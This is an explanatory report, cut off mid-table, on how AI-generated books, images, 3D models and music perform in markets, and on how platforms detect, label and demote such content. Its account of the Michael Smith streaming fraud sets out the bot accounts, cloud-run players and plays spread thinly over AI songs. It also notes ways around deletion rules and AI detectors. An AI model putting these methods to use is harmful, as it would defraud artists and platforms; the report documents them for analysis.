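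Some AI novels sold very well. The most successful earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission, from about 80,000 sales, and eight books under one author's name earned $1.7 million. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a romance writer who reportedly released more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. A producer can therefore make money from one hit or from many books that each sell few copies.

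Novels with substantial AI text also increased their share of sales, from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then these novels made up 31% of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genre, counting only books in the sample. Their share of new releases rose over the same period, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better books and how much from more of them.

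### Dilution

Chakrabarty and colleagues call it dilution when cheap books arrive faster than sales, revenue and top ranks can grow, so that the average book gets less. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of sampled novels that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling novel fell by just over half.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI. The sample contains only novels released since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new. If the same number had come out every quarter, the catalogue would still have been 13 times as large by early 2026, and much of it would have been older books that people had stopped buying. Revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

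A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales for every novel. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling novel fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline wasn't only due to AI books lowering the average. The exception was the group containing fantasy and horror, where revenue per human novel rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest in that group and was least common there.

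This is better evidence of dilution, but it isn't proof. Fantasy could have become more popular for unrelated reasons, and more inexperienced human authors may have started publishing in the other genres. The average human novel earned less in most genres, but that doesn't mean individual authors earned less on their next novel.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI had driven out established authors, who released more books from 2024 onwards. They also estimated that the number of ratings per human book stayed roughly constant. Both studies may be right, since authors can publish more while earning less from each book, and Reimers and Waldfogel cover all kinds of books rather than just self-published fiction. But constant ratings are hard to reconcile fully with falling revenue unless genre fiction suffered more than other books or prices fell.

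### Buying and borrowing

Kindle Unlimited is an Amazon subscription that lets members borrow books for a fixed fee. Members pay nothing extra to borrow another novel, so it takes only their time, much like another video in a feed. If paying for each book makes people choose more carefully, AI novels should do better where borrowing is common.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a pattern that fits this idea. Novels with no AI text had a larger share of sales than novels with substantial AI text everywhere, but their lead was smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited, by 8.5 percentage points for sales and 8.4 for revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead suggest that AI books and human books in these genres compete for the same pool of borrowers.

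The evidence for either explanation is thin. It comes from comparing a few genres, whose readers also differ in how fast they read and how formulaic they like their books. The sales data don't separate purchases from borrowing, so they can't show whether borrowers were more likely than buyers to choose AI novels. Comparing buyers and borrowers of the same books would be a much better test.

### Reviewers who suspect AI

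Buyers pay for a book before they read it, so a sale reflects what they expected, not whether the book disappointed them. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) looked for that disappointment in 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked all the flagged reviews by hand.

This suspicion appeared in only 38 of the reviews (4.4%). The share was highest in the Generative AI category, at 35.1%, but that was 13 of 37 reviews, and all 13 were about the same three books. Gardening came second with 5.7%. One reviewer of a gardening guide complained that its author didn't exist and its photographs showed the wrong plants.

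Dibia distinguishes corroborated suspicion, where several reviewers of a book point to evidence of AI writing, from ambient suspicion, where "AI-generated" just means the writing is generic. Two reviewers said that books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, were AI-generated. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13.0% blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about history, gardening or self-help. A platform that demoted every book with a review blaming AI would therefore punish some human authors, particularly those who write about AI.

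Suspicion that AI had written a book didn't show in its star rating or sales rank. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews and ranked second in its category, although half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews said that AI had written it. Bestsellers with and without accusations had similar ranks. Suspicion could still hurt sales, because all 78 books were already bestsellers, and the sample would exclude any book that suspicion had kept from selling well.

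Buyers can't easily avoid AI books. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to the company but doesn't tell customers, which angered one reviewer quoted by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

### Stock images with AI labels

Buyers of stock images can see what they are getting. In December 2022, a large stock-image platform began accepting AI images if artists labelled them. It still banned AI images of brands, so Goldberg and Lam could compare searches where AI images were allowed, such as "tennis ball", with searches for brands like Starbucks. They covered 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million images. Every image costs the same, and a subscription covers a fixed number of images, so each image a buyer chooses uses up part of their allowance.

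| Monthly outcome | Change due to allowing AI images |
|---|---|
| Active artists | +88% |
| Active artists who don't use AI | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |

Customers knowingly bought AI images, and sales of other images fell substantially. This goes against the idea that people reject AI work when they have to pay for it. Total sales grew, but artists had a harder time because the number of images grew about twice as much as sales. That implies about 22% fewer sales per new image, which is also a form of dilution.

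The platform's staff and software screened out redundant and poor images, so buyers never saw everything that was submitted. Customers can also judge a picture at a glance, whereas a novel's flaws may not appear until many chapters in. Payment is probably a better signal when people can inspect an item before they buy it.

Goldberg and Lam report that the quality of new images rose by 2%, but their main measure of quality is their model's prediction of whether an image will sell. The increase therefore means that new images looked slightly more like images that sold in the past. It is little evidence of whether customers were happier with them, because copies of old bestsellers would also score well.

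### The 3D models that "almost no one" buys

On CGTrader, a marketplace where game designers, architects and others buy digital 3D models, AI-generated models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026 (*3D Model Market Trends 2026*, 2026). 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* relied on a CGTrader press release. Tangermann's *The Economy Has Spoken* (August 2026) relied on the 404 Media article and used the headline claim that things made by AI have "almost zero value".

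These percentages are weaker evidence against AI-made models than they seem, because customers choose from the whole catalogue, not just the year's uploads. Rogelberg puts the catalogue at more than two million models and says that CGTrader had allowed AI uploads for only about a year. CGTrader reports that supply grew by 18.5%. If this means that for every 100 models at the start of the year there were 118.5 at the end, and 17.6% of the new ones were AI-made, then AI-made models were about 2.7% of the catalogue by the end of the year. A 2.6% share of purchases is about what one would expect if buyers didn't care how a model was made.

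AI models made up 2.6% of purchases but 1.1% of revenue because they sold for about 42% of the price of other models on average. Their share of purchases more than tripled during the year, from about 1% to 3.5%.

CGTrader has a reason to prefer the gloomier reading. In its announcement, it thanks the site's designers and presents the report as proof that human work held its value. Its customer survey still supports the complaint about quality, since 20% of buyers had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only after heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well. Buyers of models for 3D printing were even less impressed, and their test of quality is unusually objective because a faulty file fails to print.

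### Whether payment is a better signal

The gap in response between AI and human writing seems wider when readers pay than when they read for free. On LinkedIn, posts with more AI text got slightly more engagement than the same author's other posts. On Amazon, AI books got about a third fewer ratings than the same author's other books. But a book is much harder to write than a post, so AI may have been worse at books. The stock-image study also shows that paying customers will choose AI work when it suits them.

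Separating AI work from human work also doesn't prove that payment tracks quality. Reimers and Waldfogel originally defined quality as whatever makes people buy, and Goldberg and Lam predicted it from past sales, so neither measure could identify a bad product that sold well. Star ratings are more independent of sales, and AI books on Amazon do worse on both. This supports sales as a quality signal, but only modestly, because normally only people who chose a book rate it. Refund rates and ratings from readers who were given books at random would help.

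Experts and book buyers may prefer different books even without AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that appear in a handful of earlier books but not on the web. The figure was 41.6% for bestselling novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% for bestselling self-published novels with none, and 19.1% for novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. This suggests that the two kinds of bestseller have more in common with each other than with the books juries choose, though it isn't a measure of quality.

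Even if sales ranked every book correctly, they wouldn't stop people from publishing weak ones. Suppose a human novel earns $1,000 and takes $800 worth of work, while an AI novel earns 61% less, or $390, and costs $20 to make. Buyers clearly prefer the human novel, but its author makes a profit of $200 while the AI producer makes $370.

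## Field data from music streaming: AI tracks and fake listeners

Subscribers to a music streaming service pay a flat monthly fee, as they do for Kindle Unlimited. The service pays royalties according to plays, so a producer can make money from a song that nobody hears if software plays it. Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the most detailed figures on AI music. It has used a detector to check new tracks for AI-generated music since January 2025.

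### Uploads since January 2025

Deezer counts a track as AI-generated only if it was made entirely with a music generator such as Suno or Udio. It does not normally tag songs that combine AI with human work. The table draws on two Deezer releases, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Figures for the months in between come from VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*, Bain & Company's *In an AI Age People Still Want the Radio Star* and Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

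| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | About 10% | 90,000 |
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | Over 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 90,000 or slightly more |

AI uploads grew ninefold in a year and a half, while other uploads hardly changed. So far, AI tracks seem to have added to human music rather than replaced it. The last column also includes songs made partly with AI and any AI tracks the detector missed, so purely human output could have fallen a little.

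### How much of the listening is genuine

AI tracks get between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If AI tracks have a share *s* of all streams, their share of genuine streams is

s · (1 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.08)

which gives 0.16% when *s* is 1% and 0.49% when *s* is 3%. That is between one genuine play in 600 and one in 200. The estimate is rough because the fraud rates are for 2025 and 85% is an upper figure. An older note that Deezer still attached to its April 2026 release gives 70%, which would double both results.

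By the same figures, fake plays of AI tracks make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams, or 11% to 32% of all fake plays. At least two-thirds of the fraud that Deezer catches therefore involves music it has not identified as AI.

The hundredfold gap between AI's share of uploads (half) and its share of genuine listening (half a percent) overstates how much listeners reject AI music. As with CGTrader's 3D models, the first figure covers only new items and the second covers the whole catalogue. Suppose 10% of plays go to songs from the past year, and AI made 40% of those songs. Listeners who didn't care how a song was made would then give AI tracks about 4% of their plays. The actual share is 8 to 25 times lower, which is still a big gap, but comparing it with 40% would make the gap look ten times bigger.

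Another option is to compare AI tracks with the whole catalogue. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) gives the catalogue's size as 120 million songs, so the 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer tagged in 2025 would be about 11% of it. This comparison is also unfair to AI tracks, because famous artists get so much of the listening. A fairer comparison would be with first releases by unknown human musicians. Deezer says most AI tracks are never streamed, but it gives no matching figure for those releases.

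### Low listening by design

Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listeners can still find them by searching, but the tracks never get the test exposure a new song normally needs. Deezer attributes the tracks' low share of streams to this policy, which it says works by "drastically limiting their organic reach".

The figures therefore can't show that engagement alone would have filtered out AI music. Deezer began detecting and excluding AI tracks in the same year, so its figures include no earlier period for comparison. Without the exclusion, listeners might have skipped the tracks, or the tracks might have filled the playlists people play while they work. Deezer could test this by recommending a random sample of unlabeled AI tracks to some users and checking whether they skip those tracks more often than new human songs.

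Two later policies will make the figures even harder to interpret. In July 2026 Deezer said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud, as well as any that nobody had streamed for six months. The second policy uses engagement to decide which tracks stay, but applies that test to tracks that Deezer has cut off from most listeners. It should also make AI music look more popular per track by removing tracks with no plays.

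The six-month rule is easy to get around if fake plays go unnoticed. A bot that plays 636 songs a day, the rate in the fraud case described below, could play about 116,000 different tracks once each in six months. A producer who tried this would risk losing the tracks under the fraud rule instead.

In October, Deezer announced a setting that would let users hide AI tracks, albums and artists from search results, due before the end of 2026, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Once it is available, the AI share of listening will partly depend on how many people turn it on. Wendel also reports that Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of recommendations by August 2026. The daily upload figures add up to only about 33 million, so the 42 million may include older tracks that Deezer checked later.

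### Apple Music and Spotify

Apple Music is a better comparison. Its vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are fully AI-generated, but that they account for less than 0.5% of usage (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*). TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* reports the figure as 0.5% of users, which is a different claim. If one in every 200 songs each subscriber played were AI-generated, these songs would make up 0.5% of usage, but every subscriber would have heard some.

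Apple allows AI music, and the measures listed in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’* (2026) do not include keeping it out of recommendations. Labels could not have put listeners off either, because in May the app did not yet show them Apple's AI tags. Apple has since decided to add a "Made With AI" label, according to Barmack's *Apple Music’s Big AI Test*. Apple's figure is therefore moderate evidence that AI music attracts little listening even on a service that doesn't exclude it. But Apple relies heavily on human editors, who may rarely pick AI songs, and it removes an AI song when most of its plays are fake.

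Apple says less than 0.5% of its streams are manipulated, compared with Deezer's 8%. Apple fines the suppliers of manipulated tracks, and Schusser says this has cut fraud by 60%. The two companies may also define or detect fraud differently. Each can count only the fake streams it detects, so a service with poor detection would also report a low rate.

Spotify might once have offered a cleaner test. McNeal's *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026) reports that Spotify said in October 2026 that it had removed more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks from recommendations over the previous year, and had deleted more than 75 million spam tracks. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026) describes a plan to put badges on AI artists and keep them out of recommended playlists. Smaller services go further. Bandcamp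 bans AI tracks, and Tidal pays nothing for them.

### AI songs that found an audience

Some AI songs have done very well. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music, pictures and life story were all AI-generated, passed a million Spotify streams within weeks in 2025, before the public learned it was AI, so curiosity about AI can't explain those early plays. *Heart on My Sleeve*, which imitated the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, got millions of plays in 2023. *The Artist is Present* (2025) reports 3.3 million streams for "BBL Drizzy", an AI song that the producer Metro Boomin remixed, and notes that many listeners did not know such tracks were AI-generated. By September 2025, AI music had also entered charts in Europe, according to *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025).

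So AI music can win listeners when they come across it, which fits a survey for Deezer in which almost nobody could reliably tell it from human music by ear. But these hits are a handful among tens of millions of tracks. Two of them also benefited from famous people, since one used their voices and a well-known producer remixed the other.

### How streaming fraud makes money

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide their royalties pro rata, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. They put a share of their revenue into a pool, then pay each artist according to that artist's share of all streams. If the pool is R, real listeners play S songs and a fraudster adds F fake plays, the fraudster collects

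R · F / (S + F)

If a service splits $1 million across 200 million real plays, each play earns half a cent. Someone who adds 2 million fake plays collects about $9,900. The service still pays out $1 million, and every other artist gets about 1% less, which few of them would notice.

According to CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud*, the fraud is profitable because royalties can exceed the price of the subscriptions, at least until the service detects it. A bot that plays 636 songs a day at half a cent each earns $3.18 a day, or about $95 a month. If its subscription costs $11 a month, it recovers that within four days. The fraud would not work if the service divided each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played, because a bot could then never earn more than its own fee.

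A fraudster also needs a lot of songs to avoid notice. A thousand such bots playing one song by an unknown artist would give it more than 230 million plays in a year, and someone at the service would question that. Spread over 100,000 songs, the same plays come to about six a day per song.

### The case of Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme like this from 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how he bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts under false names. As many as 10,000 accounts were active at a time. Smith used family plans to lower the price per account, and debit cards in invented names to make the payments look unrelated. The accounts ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small programs played his songs continuously.

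In October 2017 Smith calculated that the bots would earn about $1.2 million a year. There were 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each, and each of the 1,040 bots could play about 636 songs a day. That made 661,440 plays a day at half a cent each.

Smith's main constraint was a shortage of songs. His own catalogue was too small, and he couldn't get enough songs from a music publicist's catalogue or by trying to sell fake plays to other musicians. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to a partner in 2019, and he explained that a song with too many streams "comes down".

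By then Smith had turned to AI. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied thousands of songs a week, under a contract for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. Smith paid $2,000 a month or 15% of the songs' streaming revenue, whichever was more. At the minimum payment and maximum number, each song cost 20 cents. The supplier told Smith that this was not music but "instant music". The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names, so Smith generated song and artist names, including the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist "Calm Baseball".

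In February 2024 Smith boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. If there were 400,000 songs, each would have averaged about 10,000 plays over five years, or five or six a day. In 2018 and 2019, distributors and a streaming service had accused Smith of faking plays, but Smith denied it and continued for another five years.

On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on October 6 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted close to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). Smith also agreed to give up $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*), although the indictment had alleged more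 than $10 million.

The money from Smith's scheme could only have come from other artists, because the royalty pool was pro rata. Each of them probably lost only a tiny amount, and Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected them.

The fraud began before Smith had any AI songs, and it depended on fake listeners throughout. AI let him spread the plays across as many songs as he wanted. A song with six plays a day doesn't enter a chart, so Smith collected royalties without making any song look like a hit. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how fake plays affect ranking than about how they affect payment.

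### Fake stars on GitHub

Other people buy engagement to make one item look popular. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can star projects. Many people treat a high star count as a sign that a project is good and safe to use, and sellers offer stars in bulk.

A team led by Hao He of Carnegie Mellon University searched GitHub's public activity records from 2019 to 2024 for fake stars. They looked for accounts that gave a star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspected fake stars, with a surge in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. The true number could be higher, since a careful seller would avoid both patterns, or lower, since some of the suspected stars may be real.

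Bought stars also attracted real ones, but for less than two months, after which they became a handicap. Programmers who try a bad project don't recommend it, so the effect resembles the recovery of the better songs in the Music Lab experiments. The correction comes too late for people who download malware in the first week.

### What fake audiences do to a count

Suppose 100,000 new songs come out and 1,000 of them earn 1,000 real plays each. Another 1,000 reach the same count with bought plays. A song with 1,000 plays then has an even chance of being a real success. Now suppose 900,000 AI songs that nobody wants are added, and the producers of 1% of them buy 1,000 plays per song. There are then 10,000 fake successes and 1,000 real ones, so the chance falls to about 9%. The service would have to catch nine out of ten fakes to restore the even chance.

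Bots keep playing a song even if it's bad, so more data doesn't make plays a reliable measure of quality. Completion rates are no more reliable than total plays, because a bot can play every song to the end.

A platform can limit the influence of bots by choosing who judges a track. If 2% of accounts are bots and the platform picks 100 test listeners at random, about two will be bots. Their owner can't send in more, whereas anyone with enough accounts can inflate an open play count. But platforms often pick test audiences by taste, and a bot that has spent a month playing ambient piano will look like an ideal listener for the next ambient piano track.

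## Ranking by origin: credentials, detectors, labels and filters

Bots can inflate any engagement count, and people can click on things and later regret it. A platform can avoid both problems by ranking on provenance, which is information about who or what made an item and how it was altered. Deezer does this when it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. The platform first has to find out where an item came from, which it can do using signed metadata, watermarks, AI detectors or the creator's own word.

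### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its basic unit is the manifest, a set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or AI generator writes the manifest and adds a fingerprint computed from the file, so the manifest fits only that file.
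2. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate shows which company the key belongs to.
3. If someone edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software records the edit and signs again.
4. A platform checks the signatures and the fingerprint. The check fails if anyone has changed the file or the manifest without signing again.

A valid manifest proves that a certain company's device or software made the statements it contains about a file, but not that the picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes this as the difference between provenance and authenticity. If someone photographs an AI picture on a screen, the camera will sign the result as a genuine photograph.

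Manifests are also easy to lose. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, and people who run open-source generators on their own computers can avoid them, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out. A missing manifest is therefore almost no help in telling whether AI made the file.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes content in ways that people don't notice but a matching program can detect. Other companies have adopted it, and *Dream machine* (2026) calls its use across vendors the closest thing the industry has to a common mark applied when AI generates something. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found SynthID in files from three of the ten AI tools they tested.

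In one simple text watermarking scheme, the generator secretly divides the possible next words into two halves at each step and favours one half. A person writing 200 words would pick about 100 from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of 7. The chance of a person reaching 140 is less than one in ten million. If someone rewrites half the words in a watermarked text with a count of 140, the count falls to about 120, which human text would reach roughly three times in a thousand. A platform with millions of human posts a day couldn't act on evidence that weak.

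A watermark shows that a participating generator made at least part of an item. Heavy editing can weaken it, and a generator that doesn't use watermarks leaves nothing to find. But watermarks survive ordinary uploading better than metadata does. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI files to social networks and downloaded them again, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find those companies' own signals. The test was small, and nobody had tried to remove the watermarks.

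### AI detectors and false accusations

An AI detector needs no cooperation from the maker, so it can check old files, screenshots and the output of any generator. But it gives a probability rather than proof.

The reported accuracy of detectors varies. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* cites research from 2023 in which leading detectors were often right less than 80% of the time, and notes that they do worse in some languages. EditLens, the detector used in the LinkedIn study, reportedly distinguishes human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated text with 90% accuracy, but it wrongly flagged 6.56% of the older posts in that study.

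How often an accusation is false depends on how much AI content there is. If a share *a* of posts is AI-generated, and the detector flags a share *d* of AI posts and a share *f* of human ones, the proportion of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − a) / (f(1 − a) + da)

The table uses 10,000 posts, the 6.56% error rate and an assumed 90% for *d*. The two shares of AI content are close to estimates reported in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026): 10% for web pages in general and just over 40% for long LinkedIn posts.

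| Share of posts that are AI-generated | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 590 | 40% |
| 40% | 3,600 | 394 | 10% |

Both rows use the same detector. As AI content spreads, its flags are more likely to be correct, but a human author's chance of being falsely flagged stays at 6.56% per post. If the errors were independent, someone who wrote twenty posts by hand would have about a 74% chance of at least one false flag.

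If a better detector falsely flagged only one human post in a thousand, just 1% of flags in the first row would be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite independent tests in which Pangram, the detector used in the studies of Amazon books, made few such mistakes. But people can still fool a detector that makes few errors on ordinary content. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one.

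### The creator's word

Creators know how they made an item, so they could in principle give the best information about its origin, but a disclosure proves only what they chose to say. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a trial in which one creator ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. It also warns that a creator could disclose removing a small object from a picture while concealing that AI had generated the whole picture.

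*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58% of the AI content in one TikTok sample and 41% in another had no label. TikTok itself had added a label in only one case, so viewers depended almost entirely on creators to disclose AI use.

### Do platforms notice the marks?

Researchers can test whether platforms label AI content by uploading AI files and checking for a label. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator uploaded 516 posts to five platforms, and only 169 (33%) got a label. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test in September with 17 files from ten tools.

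| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| Instagram | 14% of images | 82% |

Instagram's apparent sharp increase is uncertain because the audits used different tools and the second was very small. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube also appear only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to open.

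The failures are frustrating because 15 of the 17 files in September had machine-readable signs of AI. They happen partly because companies mark files in different ways. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI tool records the use of AI in a metadata field that Instagram recognised in March but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms also tend to remove the signs of AI when they process uploads, so someone who downloads a labelled video and posts it elsewhere may be sharing a file with no sign of its origin. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a record of its own labels to the files.

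Labelling is patchier among real posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. Of 400 posts found through words like "flood" and "war", 43 were deepfakes (fabrications that a viewer could mistake for the truth). Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The median deepfake in the whole sample had 160,000 views.

The researchers found a platform label or another visible disclosure on 58% of the posts they identified as AI-generated or computer-rendered. If half of a feed were AI content and a filter hid the 58% that was disclosed, about 30% of the remaining feed would still be AI. The true figure would probably be higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, and they found no clear signs in five posts that the platform had labelled.

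### What platforms do with the information

Labels are the mildest response. All four platforms in the September audit let creators add labels, and all four add some automatically. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only eight of 14 platforms with disclosure rules gave creators a labelling system. X has no general rule requiring creators to label AI content, and Instagram's rule covers realistic video and audio but not images. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels based on that system's guesses, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

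Pinterest also lets users limit AI content, and TikTok lets them ask for less of it. But most large platforms label AI content without letting users filter it out, according to AI Directory's summary of a June 2026 report by The Verge.

In July 2026, LinkedIn added a button for reporting that a post "seems like AI slop". 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* (2026) remarks on the wording, which has users judge the post rather than how its author made it. LinkedIn introduced the button alongside models meant to detect AI slop or "generally low-quality content", according to PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026). It also replaced its own AI tool for enhancing posts with a proofreader, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

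More than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks. LinkedIn then said that views of posts it classified as slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier. The drop shows that the company can reduce the reach of posts its models flag, but not that the models flag the right posts, and LinkedIn gave no figure for good posts demoted by mistake. The clicks record users' suspicion, which takes little effort to express and is easy to direct at a rival.

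Other measures cut reach or income more directly. Since August 2, Snapchat has not recommended wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026). In January, YouTube closed 16 channels under its policy on inauthentic content. Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. X limits payments for AI deepfakes, Hutchinson notes.

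### How labels change engagement

Labels can also change the engagement that a ranking system relies on. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI content. The study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%, according to Science Says' summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*.

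Creators decide what to disclose, so the TikTok data alone can't rule out other differences between the posts. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight experiments, with similar results. People felt less connected to a creator who used AI, partly because they assumed the creator had put in less effort. Doubts about the quality of the content didn't explain the drop. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded difficult to use, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

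Under engagement-based ranking, a labelled post will tend to rank below an equally good unlabelled one, even if the platform has no policy against AI. A platform that also demotes labelled posts penalises them twice.

Not every study finds this effect. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. An experiment with 911 people, described in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, found that labels helped people recognise AI content without significantly changing their willingness to like, comment or share. Both studies had small samples and could easily have missed a 7% drop. An industry test reported in TV Technology's *Study* (2026) found that labels didn't harm video advertisements either, but viewers have no friendship with an advertiser that a label could damage.

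The effect of an AI label on engagement seems to depend on the type of content. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, that used Instagram profiles labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Engagement fell when the label mentioned AI, and Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, reports that it fell most for emotional posts.

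### Labels on true headlines

A label can also make people doubt something true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each American participant saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the headlines, based on the articles, and people had written the rest. The researchers varied which headlines had an AI label, and deliberately put it on some that people had written.

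People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label saying "false". Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

The second experiment varied the explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. People became sceptical if they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no explanation, but not if they were told that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. Much of the damage therefore comes from readers assuming that a vague label means AI did all the work.

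Readers may respond differently to labels on text other than headlines. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labels didn't change how persuasive policy arguments were, even though most participants believed the labels. Unlike a headline, which readers have to take on trust, an argument gives reasoning they can judge for themselves.

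### When creators have a reason to be honest

If labelling AI content reduces engagement, creators have a reason not to do it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* models this choice. A human-made item has quality 1 and costs *c* to make, while an AI item has quality *v* and costs only δc. Creators earn engagement in proportion to quality, and the platform keeps a share *r*. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of its quality, where *f* runs from 0 to 1 and differs between creators. It might be low for a poet and high for someone who makes charts.

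If creators conceal their use of AI, the platform catches them with probability β. Viewers then discount the item further, by a factor *k*, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. The three pay-offs are:

- working by hand: (1 − r) − c
- using AI and disclosing it: (1 − r)fv − δc
- using AI and concealing it: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The table below shows what creators choose when r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8, the values the paper uses in its illustrations. It assumes that AI content is as good as human work (v = 1) at a fifth of the cost. The last row adds a policy that isn't in the paper, in which the platform halves the reach of everything it knows to be AI-generated.

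| Platform's policy | Work by hand | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for concealment | 6% | 71% | 23% |
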